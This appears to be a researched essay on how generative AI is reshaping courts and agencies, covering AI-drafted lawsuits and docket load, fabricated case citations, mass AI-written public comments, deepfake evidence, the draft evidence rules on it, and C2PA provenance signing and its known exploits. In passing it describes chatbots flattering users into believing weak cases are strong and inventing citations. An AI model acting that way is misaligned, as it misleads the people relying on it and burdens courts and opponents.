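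*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints from civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other federal laws. It scored each complaint on three traits of AI prose: sentences of even length, a varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. Complaints with high scores cited about a third more legal authorities per 1,000 words than other recent complaints. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them did not win more often.

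The two findings are compatible. After subtracting the rate the same test found before ChatGPT, only about 14% of the complaints people wrote without a court form showed the pattern, so those complaints could do somewhat worse without changing the overall figures much. Many of the recent cases are also still open, and the ones that end first may not be typical.

Cohen-Sasson gives three possible reasons for the worse results, but the data can't distinguish between them. Judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, but chatbots are better at supplying citations. Easier drafting may also attract weaker cases, as in Zhang and colleagues' model. And a chatbot that agrees too readily may convince people that a weak case is strong.

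The clearest change is in the amount of activity on the docket, the court's log of every motion, reply, order and scheduled hearing in a case. By spring 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. There were more of these cases, and each had about 23 entries instead of 17. Cases with lawyers went from about 18 entries to 22 or 23, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Even when a motion takes only ten minutes to generate, the other side still has to reply and the judge still has to rule on it.

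But cases were not taking longer to finish. Judges and clerks were either working harder or giving each filing less attention, and the docket data can't show which.

### Close to capacity

Steady case times are also weaker reassurance than they seem, because delay doesn't grow in proportion to the workload. Suppose a judge can close 400 cases a year on average. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, take a random amount of work, and go through one at a time in the order they came. If *f* is the number of filings a year, the average time from filing to closing, in years, is

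1 / (400 − *f*)

| Filings a year | Average time to close a case |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 4 days |
| 360 | 9 days |
| 380 | 18 days |
| 396 | 3 months |
| 399 | 1 year |

An extra 60 filings on top of 300 adds about five days to the wait, which few people would notice, but an extra 16 on top of 380 adds more than two months. The second delay is much longer because a judge near the limit hardly ever has enough spare time to catch up after a busy month. At 400 filings or more, the backlog keeps growing.

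The number of days is not a forecast, because real judges handle hundreds of cases at once and most cases spend most of their time waiting for the parties. The figures are also long-run averages, so a judge whose filings rose to 396 would take many years to build up a three-month wait. Delay can therefore look normal long after a court has used up its spare capacity.

By the same arithmetic, closing cases slightly faster can shorten the wait a lot. If better tools let the judge close 420 cases a year instead of 400, the wait at 396 filings a year falls from three months to 15 days. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that just over 22% of federal judges surveyed by Northwestern University researchers said they used AI tools weekly or daily.

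### Cases that don't exist

American judges follow earlier decisions, so lawyers support each legal point by citing one by its name, volume and page. A language model can write a correctly formatted citation to a decision that no court made. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with these invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712, about 90% of them from 2025. The total was over 1,200 by April 2026, with about 800 from American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The true number of filings with invented cases must be higher, because the database can include only those that somebody noticed.

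Software can catch the crudest citation errors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds. A database lookup can catch a case that doesn't exist or a case name that doesn't match the cited volume and page. Someone has to read the decision to catch a wrong page reference, an altered quotation, or a real case that doesn't support the point. As models improve, they will probably make fewer of the errors that are easy to catch, and the remaining ones will take longer to find.

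Opponents as well as judges have to check filings. A man who says he has a right to web addresses from "a.com" to "z.com" sued the organisation that oversees internet names and the company that runs .com. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that the law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for looking up his fake citations and answering what the judge called "bad faith" litigation. Unless a court orders the other side to pay, the client bears that expense even when it wins.

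Lawyers who cite invented cases in their filings face growing penalties. A federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700, possibly a record, according to OPB. Another judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponent's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. These mistakes matter most in criminal cases. Johnson's *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026) reports that a California appeals court decided in August 2026 to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors by prosecutors in four criminal cases.

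Fines are a weaker threat to people who have no money or professional licence to lose, although a judge can also throw out their case. Sanctions also do little about filings that are merely bad, and a database lookup can't detect a weak argument. In September 2026, three Florida appeal judges rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*).

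### Stopping one person

Judges can restrict individuals who abuse the right to file. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, ordered that any further papers from one litigant be "shredded without any additional notice", according to TechSpot. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction from filing papers for himself in his case. He had allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*).

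Orders restricting habitual litigants come after the damage, and each one takes a judge's time. They also apply to only one person each. Most of the extra cases come from new litigants, so a court would still have those cases even if it restricted every habitual litigant in its district. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the recent complaints that looked AI-written came from plaintiffs who had not appeared there before, compared with 70% of the others.

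### People who now get heard

Some of the extra cases come from people with good claims who could not otherwise have written a complaint. Before ChatGPT, about 390 self-represented cases a quarter settled within 180 days of filing, and by 2025 more than 900 did. Even if each plaintiff's chances have not improved, more than twice as many now get an early settlement. People who lose may also value being heard.

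Some judges say filings have improved. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, told a conference she had seen "better pleadings" from people without lawyers. She had also read a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that the cases it cited didn't exist. Even when a claim is hopeless, a clear filing saves the judge time because it is obvious what to reject.

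The gains may not go to the poorest people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose fees the court waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release, so most of the newcomers could pay the $405 fee. State courts, which handle more than 90% of American lawsuits, probably matter more to people with little money. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that panellists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described state courts where judges have more than 100 cases on some mornings and three quarters of litigants have no lawyer.

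Some plaintiffs in those courts could already file in bulk easily. Debt collectors bring many similar cases, and when a defendant doesn't respond, the judge can rule for the collector without a trial, which is called a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 such judgments in Los Angeles. In 4%, the papers had defects so serious that the collector should not have won, and in another 10%, the judge should have awarded less. Reviewers who checked such files with an AI assistant that pointed to its sources made up to 62% fewer errors and worked up to 34% faster on the requirements that involved the most searching.

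Courts were already failing to check many easily produced filings, and this hurt people who never came to court. Chatbots help those people answer the claims against them, and similar tools could help judges notice debt collectors' mistakes.

### Agencies that owe an answer

Public agencies often have to reply to each person who writes to them. British public bodies are struggling with a surge of AI-assisted complaints, which TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* calls an "AI clog". A better-written complaint may get a wronged patient or tenant a proper answer for the first time. But AI can also turn a one-line grievance into six pages of legal points, and the agency has to address each one.

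Agencies face the same pressure through the courts. Shah and Levy worry about lawsuits against the government, because AI makes them easier to file while the agency's lawyers still have to answer each one. The Vermont cases also raise a question of fairness, because if the immigration agency has a fixed number of officers and decides an application sooner when the applicant sues, everyone who didn't sue waits a little longer. Once enough people know how to sue, suing may become a routine step in the application.

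### Comments on proposed rules

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments from the public and respond to the significant points. A judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. Agencies respond to arguments rather than count votes, so they can answer 20,000 copies of one argument with a single response, but they must also answer a new argument that appears in only one letter.

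In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net-neutrality rules. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student who opposed the repeal had submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

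Most of those comments came from templates, so software could group them by their shared wording. Language models make this harder by wording every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposal to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and volunteers couldn't tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

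In 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed rules to phase out gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had organised the campaign with CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help write messages to officials. When agency staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they knew nothing about the emails. The agency's board narrowly rejected the rules. It is unclear whether the emails decided the vote, since the gas industry and many businesses had also openly opposed the rules.

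Using AI to write a comment isn't a problem in itself. Proposed rules can run to hundreds of pages, and a nurse who asks a chatbot which parts affect her clinic may tell the agency something it had overlooked. Her comment is as useful as if she had typed every word, and the agency can judge it without knowing how she wrote it. Problems arise when officials use the number of comments to gauge public opinion. Most of the Los Angeles board's members are elected local politicians, who reasonably treat thousands of letters as a sign of what voters want. The letters aren't good evidence of that if the people named on them never sent them.

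## Can recordings and documents still serve as evidence in court?

The Los Angeles air quality agency could check a suspicious email by phoning the person named on it, but a judge often can't check a suspicious video this way, because the only other person who knows what happened may be the one it incriminates. Courts still admit recordings with fairly little proof that they are authentic, which caused little trouble when a convincing forgery took skill and money.

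### A low bar

Authentication means showing a court that an item of evidence is what its presenter says it is. In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough proof to "support a finding" that the item is genuine. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. If so, the jury decides whether it is.

One witness is usually enough to authenticate a recording or document. Someone who was at the scene can say that the video shows what she saw, and someone who knows a caller's voice can identify it. The contents can also help, as when a letter mentions something only its supposed writer knew. Federal Rule of Evidence 902 accepts some items as authentic without a witness, including sealed public records, newspapers, and computer records that a qualified person has certified.

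A stricter test would have excluded a lot of genuine evidence to stop a few forgeries, and the other side can still tell the jury an item is fake. But leaving the question to the jury only works if people can recognise forgeries. *The Authentication Illusion*, a forthcoming article by three Florida State researchers, calls that ability an unstated premise of the rules, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

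### How much a video proves

Suppose that before seeing any video, a jury puts the odds that a claim is true at 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance. A video that matches the claim turns up in half of the cases where the claim is true and in 0.1% of the cases where it is false. The jury should update its odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (share of true cases with a video ÷ share of false cases with a video)

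The ratio is 0.5 / 0.001, or 500, which raises the odds to 500 to 4 and the chance that the claim is true to 99%. If easy forgery raises the 0.1% to 5%, the ratio falls to 10, the odds become 10 to 4, and the chance is 71%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 cases, of which 200 are true and 800 false. The true cases always produce 100 genuine videos, so the result depends on the number of fakes.

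| Share of false cases with a video | Fake videos | Genuine videos | Chance that a claim with a video is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 1% | 8 | 100 | 93% |
| 5% | 40 | 100 | 71% |
| 20% | 160 | 100 | 38% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 20% |

In the last row, the jury learns nothing from the video. At 71%, a plaintiff would still win an ordinary civil case, where the claim only has to be more likely true than not, but a prosecutor should lose. Some of the harm falls on the 100 people with genuine videos, who now find it harder to convince anyone.

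Nobody seems to have measured the real share of fakes. It depends on people's willingness to forge evidence as well as the cost, since forgers risk prison with or without AI. The calculation also assumes that jurors know how common fakes are. If they don't, they will keep treating a video as 99% proof even after it has become weaker evidence.

### Fakes that reached a court

The best-documented case is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. In 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that the plaintiffs had submitted two AI-generated videos of a supposed witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reproduces her reasons. The woman's accent, gestures and pauses didn't match those in a genuine video of her that was also in evidence. In the fakes she spoke in a monotone and her mouth moved out of time with the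 words. The file data for one video listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, although the plaintiffs' account required features that arrived with the iPhone 15. A still from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

Kolakowski dismissed the whole case as a punishment. She still suspected other exhibits, but wrote that she lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts evidence rules for the federal judiciary, called the video one of the worst deepfakes ever. Kolakowski caught it by watching closely, but that is little evidence that she could catch a good one.

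In a federal case in Texas, an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the details came out in court in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established whether the informant used AI, and that nothing public suggests a forensic examination caught the fake.

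Few cases are known. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial-level judges. Of the 931 who replied, 15 had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake, and 10 of those had seen it only once. The researchers could trace only four of the disputes, one of which was about a zoomed-in clip and did not involve AI.

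The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, which handle most family disputes. According to Brinsa, a Virginia state judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. Erica Yew, a judge in Santa Clara County, said she knew of no place for courts to report fakes and thought fakes were much more common than public reports suggest. Insurers may have seen the problem earlier. The British claims firm McLarens reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in early 2023, though some of those documents may have been genuine.

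### Calling a real recording fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used a 2019 article on deepfakes to describe the "liar's dividend," the advantage a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake. A guilty person can gain this advantage without forging anything, and it grows as the public learns how good fakes have become.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals misinformation, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal and then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. This response won back some support when the scandal came as a written report, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. It mostly failed when people had seen a video. That is encouraging for courts, but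 the participants weren't jurors, heard no opposing lawyer, and took part before AI video became as convincing as it is now. In an earlier British experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a political deepfake more often made viewers uncertain than deceived them, and that the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less.

Litigants have tried to cast doubt on recordings by suggesting they were faked. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash wouldn't confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were real, arguing that he is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling. In a Nevada case, *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who sued a casino after a scuffle with its security staff said that someone had inserted speech into the footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The judge watched the footage and rejected the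 claim. By then the police had supplied a sworn statement from a systems administrator, and the casino had paid for a forensic report.

Claiming that genuine evidence is fake rarely gets it thrown out, but it can cost an honest opponent money. The claim may also reach the jury. In *United States v. Martinez*, a California judge refused to let a defendant inspect the government's wiretap equipment, but said he could still tell jurors that the recordings were fake.

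Judges can stop the crudest attempts to dismiss evidence as fake. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In a New York case, a judge overturned a judgment for the defence after its lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

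### Furniture and a tattoo

Two state supreme courts reached opposite answers in 2026 about how much a video's details prove.

In Iowa, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and the tattoo on the man's hand. The police never found the device that recorded it. The defendant argued that the video might be a deepfake but offered no evidence of this. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld his conviction (Brown 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The details she recognised were enough for the video to be used as evidence, without testimony from anyone who had seen the abuse.

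New York's highest court took almost the reverse view in February, by four votes to three. *Matter of M.S.* was a family court case about videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The majority held that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. It reasoned that furniture matching the home was not enough, because most forgers start from real pictures of real places. It also noted that a man who had possessed the videos was skilled with technology. The dissenting judges objected that anyone could now say "deepfake" without evidence and force the other side to hire an expert.

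The majority is right that a matching sofa proves less than it used to. A detail helps only if it is less likely to appear in a fake than in a genuine video, and anyone with photographs of the room can now put the sofa in a fake. But the dissenters are right that requiring an expert for every video would mostly hurt people who have no other proof, including children.

### The draft rule on suspected fakes

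Capra's committee, which advises on the federal rules of evidence, has been working since 2023 on a compromise called Rule 901(c). The committee's chair, Judge Furman, includes the working draft in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Under this draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the party does so, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not before it can be admitted.

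The second step is a real change from current practice, under which a recording gets to the jury if an acquaintance recognises the voice, even when there are good reasons to suspect a clone. Something like this happened in a Virginia case, *Burnley v. Valentin*, where a man denied that the voice on a phone recording was his. The judge held a hearing and accepted the word of someone who knew the voice. Under the draft, such a witness would usually not be enough, because a good clone can fool people who know the speaker.

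The case for the draft rule depends on judges being better than jurors at spotting fakes. Capra thinks they will be, because judges see many disputes and a juror sees one. Rebecca Delfino, another law professor, would go further and have judges decide authenticity instead of juries, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Neither seems to have much evidence about how well judges spot fakes. A stronger argument for the draft rule is that a judge, unlike a juror, can order a hearing with experts before trial.

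Ed Cheng, an evidence scholar, argues against any new rule. If fakes become common, he expects jurors to stop trusting video just because it is video and to look instead at who produced it and why. Courts already treat letters this way. Anyone with a typewriter could forge a letter, but letters are still useful evidence. Capra replies that jurors would be fooled for years before they adjusted. He adds that jurors who discounted all video would treat genuine videos and fakes alike, when the purpose of a trial is to tell them apart. Both replies seem right, though the first depends on a rule arriving before jurors adapt.

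A harder problem for the draft is how much evidence the first step should require. Of the 679 surveyed judges who described what they would want from a challenger, 42% mentioned some minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement. If a sworn denial is enough, anyone willing to lie under oath can force the other side to the second step. The Iowa woman, who had no device and no eyewitness, might then have been unable to use her video. If a denial isn't enough, an innocent man placed at a crime scene by a good fake needs an expert before the judge will look into it, and he may not be able to afford one.

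In September 2026 Capra proposed listing facts that could support a challenge to a recording's authenticity, such as missing file data, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, or the absence of the original. Such a list would help an innocent defendant if the forger was careless with the file, but it would also help a guilty defendant whose accuser received a genuine video through a messaging app, which may strip out file data.

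### Opinions from a machine

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that is openly presented as AI output. Courts used to get expert opinions only from experts, whom the other side could question about their methods. Now a police officer can ask a chatbot who committed a crime and repeat the answer in court. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt, who thinks the existing rules can mostly handle AI, including forgeries, but that no rule squarely prevents testimony like the officer's.

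Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The original draft of Rule 707 applied the same test to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted "basic scientific instruments". Federal public defenders supported it because jurors may take such output as neutral, and a witness who only ran a facial recognition program can't explain how it weighed its inputs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already offering such evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

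The Justice Department opposed proposed Rule 707, saying that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs (Williams, 2026, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The first objection is weak because Rule 702 is about what witnesses say and may not apply when there is no expert witness. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. That could happen if lawyers read the rule as permission to offer a printout in place of an expert. Others thought that the term "machine-generated" was too broad, or that a test written for human experts suits software badly.

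In response, the committee rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence, require advance notice, and normally require an expert to explain how the system reached its result. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as independent tests showing a low error rate. This addresses the foundation's worry fairly well, but it would also make AI evidence expensive to use, which is hard on a defendant whose best evidence comes from a cheap and accurate program.

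### Where the rules stand

Neither rule is in force. The committee sent neither forward in May 2026, and the body above it agreed in June to leave Rule 707 for more study. On 15 October the committee heard from a panel of technical experts in Boston. Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she didn't believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in future. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell media made by recent models from real media. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, and there appears to be no later decision.

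The rulemaking process is slow, so the committee is keeping a finished text ready. Capra calculated that a draft released for comment in spring 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, so one released a year later would presumably have to wait until December 2029. Judges disagree about whether a new rule is needed. Of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55% wanted one, compared with only 5 of the 15 who had faced such a challenge. That second group is very small, but its members may have found the existing rules adequate.

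States can move faster. Since August 2025 Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. Lawyers are best placed to question their clients, but the rule does not cover the many people in state courts who have no lawyer, and the plaintiffs' own exhibits in *Mendones* suggest it might need to. As far as published accounts show, California has not adopted a comparable rule, though the agenda book mentions work on one there and in New York and Texas. In January 2025 Utah's evidence committee had before it drafts modelled on the federal proposals (Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee, *Meeting Agenda*, 2025). Bellin reports no consensus among the states.

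Canada has chosen guidance over new law. The Canadian Judicial Council warns judges about both fake evidence and false claims that evidence is fake, according to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. It advises them to decide claims of fakery on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting them merely because the technology exists nor dismissing them without consideration. An Ontario court took this approach in *R. v. Medow*, accepting that deepfakes are improving but rejecting unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was altered. Canadian lawyers still expect more fakes and more false accusations, according to Mach (2026) in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*.

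### What witnesses and devices can do

A sceptic could reply that courts never relied mainly on the recording itself. A witness had to vouch for it, a lawyer could cross-examine the witness, and investigators could examine the device. If those checks remain, easier forgery changes less than the odds example suggests.

Device records are the strongest part of this reply. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose *Forbes* article the committee reprinted, says that when someone seriously disputes a picture, examining the phone is the only consistently reliable method. A genuine photo is stored among thousands of others, with matching timestamps, locations and system logs. A screenshot of a threatening text is suspect if the text is missing from the phone's message database. He admits that a forger can use the phone to photograph a fake on a screen, which leaves a real photo on the phone,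 though an examiner can often tell.

If examining devices exposed nine in ten of the fakes in the 5% row of the table and never flagged a genuine video as fake, only 4 fakes would remain beside the 100 genuine videos. The chance that a claim with a video is true would rise from 71% to 96%. That would restore most of the videos' lost value as evidence, but only in cases where someone examines the device. In a dispute over a $2,000 deposit, neither side has good reason to pay an expert $3,000 to do this. Cameras that digitally sign their files when they record could eventually make the check cheaper.

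Cross-examination is less of a safeguard against cloned voices. A lawyer can test whether a witness is lying, but a witness who has mistaken a cloned voice for her brother's will sound honest because she is. Judges also make many decisions before any cross-examination. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, has said that his wife could clone his voice, fake a recording of him making a threat and take it to a courthouse to request a restraining order. He thinks a judge would sign the order every time. Judges often grant such orders temporarily before hearing the other side, because waiting could be dangerous if the threat is real.

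The sceptic is most clearly wrong about cases where the recording is almost the only evidence. The Iowa woman was asleep, so she could describe the room and the tattoo but not the abuse. Someone had sent her the video, and without the device that made it, an examiner had no logs or camera roll to compare it with.

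## What can provenance records such as C2PA prove?

Some recordings, like the Iowa video, reach a court without the device that made them. Provenance, the record of where a file came from and how it changed, could let an examiner check such a file without the device. The best-known system is C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed provenance records to media files, developed by a coalition of the same name. If the device had signed the Iowa video while recording it, and the record had survived forwarding, anyone with a copy could have checked it in seconds.

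### How a signature works

A digital signature depends on a pair of related numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. To sign a file, software first calculates a short number, called a hash, from the whole file. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash. The signer's device then combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

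Small numbers are enough to show how RSA, a common signature scheme, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and a photo's hash is 4. To sign the photo, the camera raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, a viewer raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the photo and its hash were now 5, the remainder wouldn't match the hash.

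To sign the altered photo, a forger needs the private key, 7. She can calculate it here from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Real RSA keys usually have more than 600 digits, and as far as the public knows, nobody can factor a well-made one.

The viewer also has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a file, signed by an issuer, that confirms a key belongs to a particular company or device. C2PA (2025) explains that the coalition deliberately reused existing technology, including X.509 certificates, the type websites use to prove their identity to a browser.

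### One photo, two records

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. Under version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026), the camera writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. One might give the camera model and location, another is a small copy of the picture, and a third is a hash of the image data. The hash won't match if someone moves the record to a different picture. The camera lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim, and stores everything inside the image file as a "manifest", which is publicly called a Content Credential.

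If possible, the camera also gets a time-stamp from an outside service, which confirms that the signature existed at a certain moment. Someone who opens the file in 2040 can then tell that the certificate was still valid when the camera signed. Without a time-stamp, the record stops being valid once the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it.

The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the record. The claim lists "created" assertions, for which the signer is responsible, separately from "gathered" ones, such as a caption that the photographer typed. A valid record can therefore contain a false caption, and a reader who overlooks the distinction may think the camera maker has confirmed it.

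The newspaper's picture editor then crops and brightens the photo. The editing program lists the original as an "ingredient", keeps the camera's manifest, and adds a second one with the edits and a hash of the new image. It signs the new manifest with its own certificate. The editor can delete the location to protect the photographer, but the new claim has to record that something was removed.

When a reader opens the published photo, her software checks the newest manifest. It tests the signature, looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list that C2PA manages, checks that nobody has revoked the certificate, and compares the hash with the image. It can't make that last comparison for the camera's manifest, because the hash there belongs to the uncropped photo, which the reader doesn't have. She can compare the small copy by eye, but otherwise she relies on the editing program's account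 of what the editor did. Apple (2026) objects to C2PA on these grounds, arguing that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can spoil the result and that viewers can't detect it.

### What a record can't show

A valid record shows whose key signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. C2PA's principles limit validation to whether the provenance data belongs to the file, has the right form and is free from tampering, and exclude judgments about whether the data is good or bad.

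A provenance record can be good evidence that a picture is synthetic, because an AI company can sign a record of having generated it and has little reason to lie about that. The record does not show that a photographed scene was real, since a camera will sign a photograph of actors pretending to fight, or of an AI-generated picture on a good screen. It usually doesn't show who took the photo either, because the signature typically comes from a device or a program.

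A missing provenance record shows very little at present. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 genuine pictures and 100 fakes, and no forger can attach a camera's record. If 3 of the genuine pictures have records, 97 genuine pictures and 100 fakes remain without them, so a picture without a record still has a 49% chance of being real. If 95 of the genuine pictures had records, only 5 would remain among the 100 fakes, and the chance would fall to 5%. A missing record is therefore informative only when almost all genuine pictures have one, and then a person with a genuine photo from an old phone that can't attach records would look like a forger.

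### The pug in the cockpit

Signatures also fail when someone gets a camera to sign content it should not. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released software for its Z6III camera with an "Authenticity Service" meant to make images more credible. Nikon suspended the service nine days later. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) identifies the almost certain cause as the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which could combine signed and unsigned photos into one authenticated file.

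Adam Horshack, who had found the flaw in his camera, then used it to get an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane signed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon later revoked every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

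Revocation works only if the checking software looks for it. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites went on accepting the forged images. It is also hard to choose the date from which a revocation should apply. If it applies only from the day the company announces it, a forgery time-stamped the week before stays valid. If it reaches back to the launch, honest owners also lose the records on their real photos, because their cameras signed those in the same way as the forgeries.

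A year later the security researcher David Buchanan attacked what he regarded as the strongest version, Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating that C2PA's testing programme currently gives. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that C2PA's checker accepted as an unedited photo from the app, and a YouTube video wrongly labelled "captured with a camera". Google seems to have removed the label by hand, and Buchanan then posted another video.

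Buchanan didn't need to extract the private key from the phone's security chip, because someone who takes control of the phone's software can have the chip sign any file. He argues that Google can't realistically fix this on existing phones because some of the weaknesses are in the hardware. Governments and forensics firms, the groups he least wants forging evidence, can also afford to hoard such attacks.

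Most people who fake a receipt or a threatening photo won't go to this trouble, so signing still makes forgery harder. But even a few signed fakes make valid records much less reliable when few genuine pictures have them. If 3 of the newsroom's genuine pictures and 1 of the fakes have valid records, only 75% of the pictures with valid records are genuine. With 95 genuine records and the same fake, the figure is 99%. A signed fake is also likely to do more damage than an unsigned one, because people will have heard that a signature proves a picture is genuine.

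### Signing at the sensor

Apple announced a different scheme in September 2026, which Gregory (2026) describes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* On the iPhone 18 Pro, the owner has to switch on a special mode, which restarts the camera in a strict state. The image sensor then signs the raw pixels itself, before any other part of the phone can access them. The signed data includes the earliest possible time the photo was taken, and the phone soon adds the latest possible time.

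The result is a "digital negative" on the phone. If the owner chooses to develop it, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the pixels just enough to make them viewable, and sign the resulting reference image. The owner can still edit the normal version, but anything she erases remains visible in the reference image.

This deals with Apple's objection to C2PA, since the viewer gets an unedited picture and no longer depends on a chain of editing programs. Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't reveal whose phone took it. Gregory calls Apple's approach to capture the most reliable so far. He has worked on such tools for more than a decade at the human rights group WITNESS and helped with C2PA's guiding principles, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

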